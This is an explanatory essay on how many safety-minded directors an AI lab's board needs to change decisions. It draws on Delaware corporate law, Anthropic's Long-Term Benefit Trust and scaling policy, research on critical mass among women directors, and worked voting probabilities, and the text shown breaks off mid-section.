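# How many safety-minded directors an AI lab's board needs before oversight changes decisions

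## What a lab's board decides and who counts as a safety-minded director

A company's board of directors holds legal authority over it. At the companies that build the most capable AI systems, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, the board can in principle delay a model, change a safety plan or dismiss the chief executive. Some directors take the possibility of serious harm from AI more seriously than others. Anyone who designs, joins or regulates such a board has a practical reason to ask how many of these directors it needs before their concern changes what the company does.

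People disagree about how many safety-minded directors a board needs, partly because they picture boards differently. Those who think boards work by persuasion look for the number at which a minority gets a proper hearing, while those who think boards work by voting look for a majority. People also disagree about which directors to count, since a director can be independent of management, expert in AI or chosen by a body that exists to protect safety without ever having opposed a risky plan. Outsiders also have little information. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, that it is hard to know how well a company is governed when it has to publish so little.

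### What a board does

Like most large American companies, Anthropic is a Delaware corporation. Under Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, the board either manages the company's business itself or, as in large companies, directs the people who do. As Anthropic explained when it announced its governance structure in 2023, the board selects and oversees the leadership team, above all the chief executive, and those executives hire and manage everyone else. The board's greatest power is therefore over the chief executive, and that power affects models only through the chief executive's decisions. The board also approves the largest plans, such as mergers, some of which need the stockholders' consent too.

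A board acts by vote, and the number of votes needed depends on attendance and the company's rules. By default, a majority of all the directors must attend for a meeting to count (the quorum), and a majority of those present decides. On a board of seven, four directors make a quorum and three of those four can pass a resolution. A company's bylaws can lower the quorum to as little as a third of the board, so that three of the seven could meet and two could decide. The rules can also require more than a majority, and the company's charter can give some directors more votes than others. The charter in force before Anthropic's stock market listing let the chief executive break ties, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026).

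Directors can also act without meeting, but only if all of them consent in writing. A single director can therefore require the board to take up a matter at a meeting by refusing to sign, but cannot determine the outcome there.

Boards do much of their work in committees. A Delaware board may delegate nearly all its powers to a committee of one or more directors, except for changing the bylaws and most matters that stockholders must approve by law. Two directors who would be outvoted on a board of seven would be a majority on a committee of three.

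A board's oversight depends on what its directors know, and most of that comes from management. Delaware law fully protects a director who relies in good faith on reports from the company's officers and employees. The law firm Perkins Coie advises that this reliance must be "eyes open", meaning directors should look at the qualifications of the people who advise them and then examine the work itself. This is hard to do when the work is a technical assessment of an unreleased AI model, written by staff who answer to the chief executive.

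*The Delaware Way*, published by the state of Delaware, explains that directors owe duties of loyalty and care to the corporation and its stockholders, and that courts generally defer to directors who meet them. A public benefit corporation is a company whose directors must balance stockholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of those affected. Anthropic has this form, and OpenAI's commercial arm took it in October 2025. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the filing for its public offering, gives the purpose in its charter as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity benefits in the long run. The form lets a board hold back a profitable model for the public's sake, but gives no one outside the company the power to make it do so. A director can lawfully vote either to release a model or to wait. Anthropic has said that only stockholders can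 elect, remove or sue directors, and that the form does not make directors directly accountable to anyone else.

### Which safety decisions reach the board

At both companies, executives ordinarily decide whether a model is safe enough. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that assesses the dangers of its models and whether their benefits justify them. Staff draft the report and collect internal criticism of it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy) then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or deployment goes ahead. They send the decision, the report and the criticism to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust only after they have decided. The Trust is a body of trustees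 who have no financial stake in Anthropic and elect a majority of its directors.

The board must consent to changes to the policy itself. The board and the Trust must both consent when "marginal risk analysis" plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, meaning that the company defends its systems on the ground that they add relatively little to the danger other developers' systems already pose. Whether this second requirement applies depends on how "major" is interpreted. The research institute GovAI, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, summarised the condition in an earlier version of the policy as a decision based "partly" on such reasoning, which is a looser test. Since the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the judgement calls on how to interpret the policy, it seems that an executive decides, at least at first, whether the directors get a vote.

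Directors learn of other matters without having to approve them. Anthropic's board gets quarterly updates on staff reports that the company may have broken the policy, and prompt notice when such a report proves correct and involves a material safety risk. If a complaint concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one director must be able to receive it. The board can also find that the public version of a Risk Report leaves out too much, which triggers an outside review for the most capable models.

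OpenAI's arrangement is similar at the executive level. According to Stokel-Walker, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, and the chief executive or a delegate makes the decision. It differs in that the Safety and Security Committee, part of the OpenAI Foundation's board, can require the company to halt a release.

The public record of a major safety decision may not show what part the board played. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in an essay that the company had delayed pretraining (the long first stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to better secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei writes that "we" made this decision and mentions no vote of the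 directors. Outsiders have no evidence of whether the board pressed for the delay, approved it, or merely heard about it.

### Who counts as safety-minded

A safety-minded director is one who gives enough weight to serious harm from AI to vote against management over it. Directors qualify by their conduct, regardless of who appointed them, what they have published or how often they mention risk in interviews.

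A chief executive who delays training for safety's sake cares about safety but doesn't count as a safety-minded director, because they add nothing to the board's ability to check the chief executive. Other executives with board seats can count if they would vote against their boss, though most people would want good evidence of that.

It also makes the count depend on how risky the proposal is. A director might oppose a release with a one-in-ten chance of disaster but accept one with a one-in-a-thousand chance. The same board can therefore have four safety-minded directors for one proposal and only one for another, so the count only makes sense for a specific proposal.

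Because votes are private, people judge directors by traits they can observe. The most familiar is independence, which means that a director is not an executive and has no material tie to the company. Delaware law has a related category, the "disinterested" director, whose approval can protect a deal between a company and its own directors or officers from legal challenge. Both ideas concern money and relationships, so a director can have no ties to a lab and still think that warnings of catastrophe are exaggerated.

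Technical expertise better predicts whether a director could find a flaw in a risk assessment than whether they would act on it when voting. AI experts disagree about how large the risks are, and a director may feel comfortable releasing a model because they understand it thoroughly.

Appointment by a safety body does not by itself show that a director is safety-minded. Anthropic's Trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, a physician-scientist and the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. In its announcement, Anthropic stressed that he had overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines in a heavily regulated industry. That experience might well make a director careful, but it is not a record of opposing an AI company's management over risk. After a close reading of the company's prospectus, the commentator Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the Trust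 looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". That is one reader's judgement of the institution, and it does not show how any single director would vote.

These tests can give very different results, as a hypothetical board shows. Suppose a lab has seven directors, and management proposes to release a model that some of the lab's testers fear could help a novice make a biological weapon. Management thinks the safeguards are good enough.

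| Director | Independent | Expert in AI | Appointed by a safety body | Would vote against the release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chief executive | No | Yes | No | No |
| Chief scientist | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Retired banker | Yes | No | No | No |
| University president | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Former aviation regulator | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Machine-learning professor | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
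| Former ambassador | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Total | 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 |

A newspaper that counted the safety body's appointees would report that safety-minded directors hold a majority on this board, but the release would pass five votes to two. The professor meets all three observable tests and still votes for it. One of the two opponents is an executive, whom a count of independent directors would leave out.

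Now suppose the testers report stronger results, and the professor and the ambassador change their minds. The board then has four safety-minded directors and the release fails, although nobody has joined or left.

### What it means for oversight to change a decision

"Changing decisions" can mean at least three things, and an argument about how many directors a board needs can't be resolved until it is clear which one is meant.

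The weakest effect is that the board discusses the concern. The former regulator asks how the testers reached their estimate, the chief executive answers, and the release goes ahead as planned. One director is enough for this, if that director knows there is something to ask. The discussion may sharpen everyone's thinking or may be a courtesy, and the minutes would probably look much the same either way.

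A stronger result is a modified proposal. The company still releases the model, but with an extra safeguard, to fewer customers or on a later date. A delay with an end point counts as a modification, so Anthropic's six-week postponement was one, whoever was behind it.

The strongest effect oversight can have is to stop a proposal, so that the model is not released unless management returns with a different case and the board accepts it. The number of votes this takes depends on whether management needs the board's permission. Suppose six of seven directors attend and split evenly. If the release requires board approval, the three opponents can block it, because three votes in favour are not a majority of six. If executives can release the model on their own authority, the same three opponents are one vote short of a resolution to halt it. (A tie-breaking vote for the chief executive would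 defeat them in both cases.) This difference matters a great deal at Anthropic, where the board ordinarily hears of decisions on Risk Reports after executives have made them. The directors can still discuss a decision, and they keep their general authority over the chief executive, but those who object have to assemble a majority against something already under way.

A board can stop or change a proposal in two ways. Overruling is a board decision that rejects or alters what the chief executive proposed. Anticipated reaction is when management drops or changes a proposal because it expects the board to object, which produces no vote and usually no record. A board that has never refused a proposal may therefore be powerless, or it may be so strong that nobody brings it anything it would refuse, and counting refusals won't show which.

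### Four answers

One view is that about three safety-minded directors, or a third of the board, are enough for their concerns to influence the board's decisions. Another is that they need a majority of the votes. Others hold that a small committee is enough if it has the power to halt a release. The most pessimistic view is that no number is enough, because employees, investors and executives can make a board reverse even a decision it was entitled to make.

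## The case for three directors or a third of the board

The view that about three safety-minded directors, or a third of the board, would be enough comes from research on women directors. On this view, three directors on a board of nine could change what the other six think even if they lost every vote. The findings about women may not apply to directors who share a concern about safety, and they are weaker than the popularity of the number three suggests.

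### Kanter's account of tokenism

In the 1970s the sociologist Rosabeth Moss Kanter studied women working in a large American corporation. Her paper *Some Effects of Proportions on Group Life* (1977) defines a token as a member of a small minority whom the majority treats as a representative of a category rather than as an individual. This definition depends on the proportions of the group, whereas Americans already used the word for someone whom an employer or school took in for appearances. *Tokenism and Women in the Workplace* (Zimmer, 1988) gives the example of Southern schools and businesses that admitted a few Black people in the hope of satisfying federal desegregation orders.

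Kanter sorted groups into four types by the relative size of their minority. According to *Gender Diversity in the Boardroom and Firm Performance* (Joecks, Pull and Vetter, 2012), a uniform group has no minority, a skewed group has a minority of up to 20%, a tilted group 20–40%, and a balanced group 40–60%. On a board of ten, one woman makes the group skewed, three make it tilted and five make it balanced. The majority controls the culture of a skewed group, but in a tilted group minority members can form alliances and start to influence the culture.

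Kanter described three effects of being a token, or rare member of a group. One is unusual visibility. A lone woman among nine men gets far more than a tenth of the attention, so people notice her mistakes and she feels pressure to perform. As more women join, that attention spreads across them.

A token's presence also reminds the majority of what they have in common, and they respond by drawing a sharper line between themselves and the token, for instance by keeping their informal conversations to themselves. This is harder to do when the outsiders make up a third of the group and have one another for company.

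Finally, colleagues distort what they see of a token to fit a stereotype, which traps the token in a role. If a board has only one woman, the other directors have no one else to check their stereotype against. If three women on the board disagree about an acquisition, the other directors will find it hard to keep believing that all women think alike about acquisitions.

*Does Critical Mass Matter?* (Broome, Conley and Krawiec, 2011) quotes Kanter as attributing women's experience to "rarity and scarcity, rather than femaleness per se". If she was right, other conspicuous minorities should have similar trouble, which is why people apply her account to safety-minded directors. She also warned that two people are not always enough to overcome tokenism and support each other.

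Other researchers doubt that adding people solves the problem. Zimmer argued that scarcity alone does not explain how men reacted to women colleagues, and saw no evidence that equal numbers would solve women's problems at work. Tolbert, Andrews and Simons, in *The effects of group proportions on group dynamics*, note that theories of competition between groups predict that relations will get worse as a minority grows. Hewstone, Crisp and colleagues (2006), in *Tokens in the Tower*, tested Kanter's three effects among men and women in universities, comparing skewed settings with tilted ones. Proportions affected only how alike the members of each sex seemed. Both men and women saw women as the more uniform group, especially where women were rarer. This finding supports Kanter on stereotyping, but not on visibility or contrast.

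### Where "three" and "30%" came from

According to Broome and colleagues, the political scientist Drude Dahlerup borrowed the phrase "critical mass" from physics in a 1988 article on women in Scandinavian politics. Kanter did not use it. Dahlerup gave 30% as the share at which people say a large minority can make a difference. She discussed changes both in how women politicians worked and in policy, but later concluded that numbers may affect how well women can do the job and have little to do with which policies result. People add safety-minded directors to a board to change its decisions, which is the kind of effect Dahlerup no longer expected from numbers.

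Later writers disagree about where Kanter set the threshold. Schwartz-Ziv (2017), in *Gender and Board Activeness*, puts it at 35%, while Joecks and colleagues put the end of tokenism at 20%. Tilbury and Sealy (2024), in *Seen and not heard*, apply the word "token" to minorities of less than 15%. Two women on a board of eleven hold 18% of the seats, so they are tokens under the 20% threshold but not the 15% one, and they fall well short of 35%.

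The number three seems to have begun as a conversion of the percentage. Schwartz-Ziv traces it to writers in the 1990s who, following Kanter, argued for three women directors, about 35% of an average-sized board. Because "three" and "a third" are forms of the same idea, evidence for one is not independent support for the other.

### What directors report

*Critical Mass on Corporate Boards* (Kramer, Konrad and Erkut, 2006) did much to popularize three women as the critical mass for a board. It drew on interviews with 50 women directors, 12 chief executives and seven corporate secretaries from the thousand largest American companies. Nine of the chief executives were men, according to the Wellesley Centers for Women, the research institute behind the project.

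Interviewees described lone women whose colleagues ignored them and left them out of social events and even some discussions about decisions. Two women could help each other. If one raised a topic and the board moved on, the other could bring it back, and they could plan together how to raise something awkward. But everyone remained conscious that they were women. With three or more, the women disagreed openly with one another and the men began to treat them as individuals, much as Kanter would have predicted. Kramer and colleagues also concluded that boards with three women were much less likely to dismiss difficult problems.

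That last finding, which a safety-minded minority would hope for, rests on what people remembered about comfort and attention, and the researchers did not compare the boards' decisions. A 2005 count found three women on the boards of only 76 of the 500 largest American companies, and those companies may have been unusual in other ways too.

Broome and colleagues asked similar questions and got different answers. They held 48 interviews (their abstract counts 46), 40 of them with people who had sat on public companies' boards, including 24 women. Many of the women had spent their careers as the only woman in the room and took some pride in it. Some felt more at ease when other women joined, but they all said they had been effective alone. The researchers found little sign that having more women changed how boards acted, except in employee relations.

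The individual stories differ on how much the number of women mattered. One director had relayed senior women's request for flexible hours without success, because she was "the solo voice and it wasn't a strong enough voice". On another board, two women said that management's projections were unrealistic, and it turned out that all the men thought so too but had kept quiet. Two voices were enough there because the men already had doubts. A third interviewee described a board on which three women had little standing. At least one of the three thought this was because she was a woman, while the interviewee thought the women's careers had stalled as the company outgrew them.

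These interviews also have weaknesses. The researchers found people through personal contacts and referrals, and they raised the topic of critical mass themselves. Directors who have built long careers as the only woman on a board are also the least likely to say they needed other women there, and those who found it unbearable may have left before the interviews.

Broome and colleagues also point out that if larger numbers free women to disagree with one another, as Kanter's account holds, the women become less likely to press a common view, so three directors can each be heard as an individual but want different things.

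Speaking is also different from being heard, and De Masi, Słomka-Gołębiowska and Paci build this distinction into their research in *Gender diversity on corporate boards*. Tilbury and Sealy looked for the difference by observing three boards that each had at least three women and interviewing their members. They found signs that women still had trouble getting into the discussion, particularly during critical debates. The women supported one another in order to be heard. Kramer and colleagues had counted such support as a benefit of having a second woman, but Tilbury and Sealy see it as "process loss", meaning difficulties between members that keep a group from doing as well as it could.

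They suggest that on some boards being a woman marks a director as lower status, which adding a third woman may do nothing to change, and they advise chairs to watch for interruptions. Three boards are too few to show how common the problem is, but enough to show that having three women doesn't reliably solve it.

### Innovation and profit

Researchers in Norway used data on 317 companies from 2005 and 2006 to compare boards with no women, one, two, or at least three. According to a summary by Joecks and colleagues, companies with three or more women directors were more innovative. However, the companies rated their own innovation, so the result partly reflects how they saw themselves.

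Joecks and colleagues used a more objective measure, return on equity, which is a company's annual profit as a percentage of its shareholders' capital. They studied 151 listed German companies between 2000 and 2005. The study concerns the supervisory board, one of each company's two boards, which appoints and monitors the managers. Each observation in the table is one company in one year.

| Women on the supervisory board | Observations | Average return on equity |
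| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 394 | 9.6% |
| Under 20% | 360 | 7.7% |
| 20% to under 40% | 79 | 12.3% |
| 40% or more | 5 | 12.4% |

Companies with a few women on their boards did worse than those with none, and companies with 20–40% did better than those with a few. The researchers then fitted a curve so that their results wouldn't depend on Kanter's boundaries. They measured diversity with an index, H, equal to 4*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of women. H is 0 for an all-male board and 1 for an evenly divided one. Their main estimate was that a company's return on equity differed from that of a company with an all-male board by −18.2H + 21.1H² percentage points.

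Compared with an all-male board, the estimated return is 3.8 points lower with 10% women (where H is 0.36), 3.0 lower with 20%, 0.4 lower with 30%, and 2.0 higher with 40%. The 30% that people quote from this study is therefore the share at which mixed boards have about the same estimated return as all-male ones. The curve is lowest at a little over 10% and rises smoothly from there, with no jump at 30%, but a curve of this form could not show a jump even if there were one.

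The curve also did not hold up when the researchers used other measures of performance or different controls, and they call their evidence for 30% "rather tentative". Only about one observation in ten came from a board with at least 20% women.

Counting the number of women gave more robust results. Companies with three or more women had returns 5.2 to 7.5 points higher than companies with one, depending on the method, and the result held for other performance measures. But the comparison was with one woman, not two, so it doesn't show that the third made the difference. Companies with two women had returns 2.1 to 2.8 points higher than those with one, a gap too small to distinguish from chance. Taken at face value, these estimates fit a steady rise better than a threshold at three.

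### What boards did in their meetings

Many things besides the board affect a company's profit. Schwartz-Ziv measured the board's influence more directly by reading the minutes, which record who said what, of 11 companies in which the Israeli government held a substantial stake. For each of 1,313 issues at 155 board meetings, she noted whether the board asked for more information or took an initiative, such as revising the terms of a lease that management wanted approved. The table gives the share of issues on which the board did either.

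| Number present | Board acted, by number of women | Board acted, by number of men |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 or 1 | 9.6% | 4.0% |
| 2 | 11.0% | 4.4% |
| 3 | 17.0% | 12.6% |
| 4 or more | 13.1% | 13.3% |

Schwartz-Ziv then allowed for differences between companies, topics and directors' backgrounds. Boards with at least three women and three men present were 9.8 percentage points more likely to act than other boards, an increase equal to 79% of the average rate of 12.4%. Having at least two of each sex made no detectable difference.

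The women themselves became more active, as Kanter's account implies. On average, a woman director acted on her own on only 0.8% of issues, and having at least three women on the board raised that by 1.4 percentage points. About four directors typically attended committee meetings, and having one or two of each sex made no difference to how often the committee acted. Women were more active than men in committees, perhaps because it is easier to speak in a small group.

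Asking for an update is a milder form of oversight than overruling a chief executive. Schwartz-Ziv also found that, across all 34 of the government's companies between 2000 and 2009, poor financial results were more likely to coincide with a change of chief executive when the board had at least three directors of each sex. Those companies changed chief executive 59 times, and the data don't show how many of those changes the board forced.

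### Whether anyone has found a threshold

Most of this research assumes a threshold and then checks whether boards above it differ from boards below it. Schwartz-Ziv writes that she assumes a threshold, based on Kanter. The same approach dominates the much larger literature on corporate social responsibility, meaning companies' social and environmental conduct and what they publish about it. *Board Gender Diversity and Corporate Social Responsibility* (Velte, 2025) reviewed 92 statistical studies of critical mass in that field. The most common measure was "at least three women", used 71 times, followed by "at least two", used 41 times.

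Velte concludes that having at least three women on the board tends to go with better results, but the evidence is mixed. Among studies that counted women in countries with a single-board system, 26 found a positive link and 14 found none. He counted statistically significant results without weighing them by effect size or sample size, so a tiny effect in a large sample counts as much as a big one. Studies that find no link may also be less likely to be published, which would tilt the count further.

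Even a positive result for "at least three" would not establish a threshold. Suppose each woman on a board adds two points to a score, so that boards with none, one, two, three and four women score 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8. If these five kinds of board are equally common, boards with at least three women average 7 and the rest average 2. A researcher who compares only these two groups will find a five-point gap at the "critical mass", although the third woman added no more than the first. Dividing the boards at two women also gives a five-point gap. This may be why Velte's review contains positive findings for two, three and four women.

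Researchers have to compare each number of women directors with the next to find a real threshold. Schwartz-Ziv made more of these comparisons than most. She found no linear or U-shaped relationship between the share of women on a board and how active the board was, and no effect when she tested for two directors of each sex. A jump between two and three therefore fits her data better than the alternatives she tried.

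The underlying figures are less convincing. A rough calculation from the table suggests that chance would produce a gap as large as the one between two and three women about one time in twenty if the issues were independent. Issues raised at the same meeting are not independent, so chance could produce such a gap more often. Activity also falls back when there are four or more women, which does not fit a simple step up at three.

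### Whether the number or the share matters

The studies can't separate "three" from "a third" because most of the boards were similar in size. About eight directors attended the average Israeli board meeting, so three women made up 37% of those present. When Schwartz-Ziv used a range of 35–65% women instead of a count, she again found more activity, by 6.9 points, but she did not test the two measures against each other. The German boards averaged 11.45 members, so 30% is 3.4 people, which Joecks and colleagues round to "about three".

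The German boards did vary in size, up to 21 members. Three women on a board of 21 make up 14% and would be tokens by any of the thresholds attributed to Kanter. Comparing large and small boards with three women each could show whether the number or the share mattered, but Joecks and colleagues don't report such a comparison. Velte warns that larger boards reach three women more easily, so studies that count women may partly measure company size. He recommends percentages, but the studies that use them have cut-offs ranging from under 10% to over 50%, and he could draw no clear conclusion from them.

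Whether the threshold is three directors or a third of the board depends on why a small minority has little influence. If safety-minded directors mainly need allies who will return to a subject after the chair has moved on, their number should matter, and three might be enough on a board of any size. If the problem is that they stand out, their share of the board should matter, and a board of fifteen would need five. On a board of seven, three directors make up 43%, which is a balanced group in Kanter's scheme, and a majority would take only one more.

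### How far companies' choice of directors explains the results

Companies that choose three women as directors may already differ from those that choose none. Large companies are more visible, face more pressure to appoint women and find it easier to attract good candidates. Broome and colleagues say they have no evidence about whether company success or board diversity came first. In their reading of the wider research, studies with strong controls for this problem have generally found no evidence that diversity affects performance.

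Joecks and colleagues addressed part of the problem by relating each year's profit to the previous year's board. This makes it less likely that a good year led to the appointments, but it doesn't account for lasting differences between companies. They decided against the usual remedy, comparing each company only with itself over time, because the make-up of more than a third of the boards never changed.

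The Israeli study is stronger here. Government ministers appoint the directors of these companies, and since 1993 the law has required most of them to give women appropriate representation. Schwartz-Ziv could also compare different meetings of the same board, because attendance varied.

Another possibility was that women turned up when they expected a lively meeting. She tested this using committee schedules. The companies paid directors by the meeting, so those with a committee on the same day had more reason to attend the board meeting. The companies usually fixed the dates six to twelve months ahead, well before anyone had written an agenda. The link between three women and a more active board remained when she relied on differences in attendance that came from these schedules. This is the best evidence in this literature that numbers change behaviour, though it comes from only 11 companies.

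Norway offers a test in which companies had much less choice. From 2008, the law there required women to hold at least 40% of board seats at public limited companies, which took boards past every proposed threshold. According to Schwartz-Ziv's summary of studies by Ahern and Dittmar and by Matsa and Miller, the companies' value and profitability fell in the short term, and the new directors were younger and less experienced than those already serving.

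Their inexperience may explain the fall, in which case the results are little evidence for or against a critical mass. They are still a reason not to rely on numbers alone. A lab that had to find three safety-minded directors quickly could have the same problem, because there may be few safety-minded people with the standing to persuade a board.

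## The case for a majority of votes, and Anthropic's trust

A group of directors with most of the votes does not need to persuade anyone else. If four of seven directors vote to postpone a model, the chief executive has to postpone it, and the same four can dismiss a chief executive who refuses. If only three vote to postpone it, the chief executive can release it anyway. People who think only a majority counts see the research on women directors as evidence about how well boards listen. The Israeli boards with at least three women asked for more information and took more initiatives, but management can usually supply more information without changing its plans.

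This argument is most convincing when a lot is at stake. Management may grant a minority another week of testing to avoid conflict, since it loses little by doing so. It is unlikely to give up a six-month lead over a competitor for the same reason. Minority influence is therefore likely to be weakest on the decisions that safety-minded directors care about most.

Long before a contested vote, a majority can also put a subject on the agenda, decide who sits on which committee, hire outside experts to check a risk assessment, and replace the chief executive with someone more careful. Even anticipated reaction may depend on who would win a vote, because an executive who expects four directors to reject a plan will probably change it before the meeting, but has less reason to change a plan that only three will oppose.

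A majority of votes is not always enough. It binds management only on matters that come before the board, and when a majority of OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive in November 2023, he returned within days.

### A worked example with seven directors

A hypothetical example shows how much difference the fourth vote makes. All seven directors vote on whether to halt a release, and the motion needs four votes. Some directors are committed, meaning they will certainly vote for the halt. Each of the others votes for it with the same probability, independently of the rest.

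Suppose this probability is 0.2. With three committed directors, the motion needs one of the other four. The chance that all four refuse is 0.8⁴, or 41%, so the motion passes 59% of the time. With two committed directors, it needs two of the other five. There is a 33% chance that none of them joins and a 41% chance that exactly one does, so the motion passes 26% of the time. The table gives the chance of success at this probability, a lower one and a higher one.

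| Committed directors | Others join with probability 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.3% | 3% | 29% |
| 1 | 2% | 10% | 46% |
| 2 | 8% | 26% | 66% |
| 3 | 34% | 59% | 87% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

When the probability is 0.2, the second committed director adds 16 percentage points to the chance that the concern succeeds, the third adds 33 and the fourth adds 41. The third makes a large difference because the group is then only one vote short of a majority. A researcher who compared many boards like this would see the concern usually fail with one or two committed directors and usually succeed with three, and might well report a critical mass of three, even though no director had become more persuasive or less of a token.

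A larger board needs more committed directors before the chance of success jumps. With fifteen directors and eight votes needed, a third committed director raises that chance only from 3% to 7%, and the sixth and seventh raise it the most.

Now suppose that larger minorities really are more persuasive, as Kanter's account implies. Let each uncommitted director join with a probability of 0.1 when there is one committed director, 0.2 when there are two and 0.4 when there are three. The concern then prevails about 2%, 26% and 87% of the time. The third director adds 61 points, but 33 of them would have appeared with no gain in persuasiveness at all. If safety-minded directors on small boards start winning once there are three of them, that alone won't show that they have changed how their colleagues think. (The arithmetic is a less likely explanation for the jump in the Israeli minutes, which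 mostly concerned milder things than contested votes.)

Real directors also watch one another, which changes the pattern. In the second column of the next table, the uncommitted directors declare their positions in turn. Each joins with probability 0.2 until one has joined, and with probability 0.5 after that. In the third column, they all follow the same colleague, who joins with probability 0.2.

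| Committed directors | Others decide independently | One recruit encourages the rest | Others move as a bloc |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3% | 26% | 20% |
| 1 | 10% | 36% | 20% |
| 2 | 26% | 47% | 20% |
| 3 | 59% | 59% | 20% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If recruits encourage one another, small minorities succeed much more often and the jump at three disappears. If the other directors all follow one colleague, adding a second or third committed director doesn't improve the chance of success. That colleague may well be the chief executive, and then the chance of success on anything the chief executive cares about could be far below 20%. Only the fourth committed director has a large effect regardless of how the others behave, which is the best mathematical argument for a majority.

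A bare majority relies on the four directors staying committed, because a resignation or a change of heart can end it. If each of the four has a 10% chance of backing down, and each of the other three has a 20% chance of joining them, the motion passes about 80% of the time. A fifth committed director raises that to about 95%.

### Why Anthropic created the Trust

Anthropic's charter lets a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, choose a majority of the company's directors. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, the company wanted to commit itself to safety while making profits for investors. The directors of a public benefit corporation such as Anthropic still answer to its stockholders, so the company created the Trust as a stockholder with a different motive.

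Anthropic's 2023 explanation of the design begins with externalities, which are costs and benefits that fall on people who never agreed to them. Customers and suppliers can bargain with an AI company, but the public can't bargain with it over the risk of a catastrophe. Anthropic argued that laws and social norms had not caught up with the technology, while the usual rules of corporate governance push directors towards stockholders' financial interests. If trustees with no stake in the company elect most of the directors, those directors have a reason to give the public's interests proper weight.

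The designers expected the Trust to intervene in rare and extreme situations, not in ordinary business. Their example was making sure the company's leaders have an incentive to examine future models for catastrophic risks instead of putting speed to market above everything else.

The Trust is legally a purpose trust, so its trustees serve a stated purpose, here the same as Anthropic's, instead of named beneficiaries. An early version appeared in the company's investment documents in 2021. The Trust was not due to elect a director until 2023, which gave lawyers and academics time to look for weaknesses. Anthropic then created Class T stock, which only the Trust holds, and phased in the Trust's power to elect directors. The company reasoned that a young business works best with few people to consult and needs more checks as its effects on society grow. Anthropic called the arrangement an experiment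 and said it was not ready to recommend it to others.

### Who sits on the board

The Trust has had the right to elect four of the seven directors since February 2026, according to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*. In April it appointed Vas Narasimhan, which gave its appointees a majority. They held it for less than seven weeks. Jay Kreps, a technology executive whom the Trust had appointed earlier, resigned in May, and loops presumes that he had a conflict of interest. The Trust had not replaced him by 7 October, when the board looked like this:

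| Director | Background or position | Elected by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive and co-founder | Common stockholders |
| Daniela Amodei | President, co-founder and chair of the board | Common stockholders |
| Yasmin Razavi | Investors' choice | Preferred stockholders |
| Reed Hastings | Co-founder of Netflix | The Trust |
| Chris Liddell | Former Trump White House official | The Trust |
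| Vas Narasimhan | Chief executive of Novartis | The Trust |
| Vacant | Kreps's former seat | The Trust |

Anthropic filed for its public offering later that month. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on the filing, mentions Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan but no fourth appointee. It is unclear whether the Trust has filled the seat since. The final prospectus confirms that the Trust can elect four directors, but that right is worth less while one seat is empty. Zinner also notes that one of the four seats requires additional approval. If somebody outside the Trust can refuse a candidate for that seat, the trustees can count on choosing only three directors by themselves.

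With one seat empty, the Trust's appointees and the other directors had three votes each. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, could cast a second vote to break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. This mattered most where management needed the board's permission. For example, if the board split three to three on a proposal from Anthropic's executives to weaken its safety policy, with the Trust's appointees opposed, the tie would ordinarily block the change, but Amodei's second vote would let it through. It is not clear whether the new charter that came with the listing kept the tie-breaking vote.

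In the earlier example, four committed directors on a full board of seven always win. If one leaves, the remaining three need at least one of the other three to join them, which happens 49% of the time if each joins with a probability of 0.2. At Anthropic, two of the other three were the company's top executives, so the chance of passing a proposal they opposed would probably have been lower.

### What the Trust can block

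Press accounts differ on how much the trustees can do by themselves. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that the trust can block important company decisions under unpublished provisions. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) points out that the October filing explicitly denies the trustees authority over day-to-day management or strategy.

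Both could be right if the Trust's blocking power covers only a few kinds of decision. In one known example, Anthropic's safety policy requires the Trust's consent when marginal risk analysis plays a major role in a decision. The company must also notify the Trust before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. Notice is weaker than a veto, and loops supposes it is meant to give the Trust time to act through its directors.

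The Trust's main power is choosing those directors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says the Trust can generally remove the directors it elects (the Class T directors) as well as appoint them. Suppose all four Class T seats are full, management plans to release a model that the trustees think is too dangerous, and two of the four directors support the release. The trustees could replace those two with directors who oppose it. The four Class T directors could then order a halt even if the other three directors disagreed.

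To do this, the trustees would have to hear about the release in time, agree that it was unacceptable, and find two suitable people willing to join a board in the middle of a dispute. More than four months after Kreps left, they had not filled one ordinary vacancy. They might move faster in an emergency, but removing directors seems unlikely to stop a release that is a week away. It is better suited to changing how a board behaves over a year or two.

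Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had found no explicit requirement in the prospectus for executives to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model. The board ordinarily hears of such decisions afterwards, so even if all four Class T directors were safety-minded, they would usually be trying to reverse a decision already made.

### The founders' share and the rules for changing the Trust

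On 20 November Anthropic (2026) announced the closing of its public offering. The new charter divides the company's stock into five classes.

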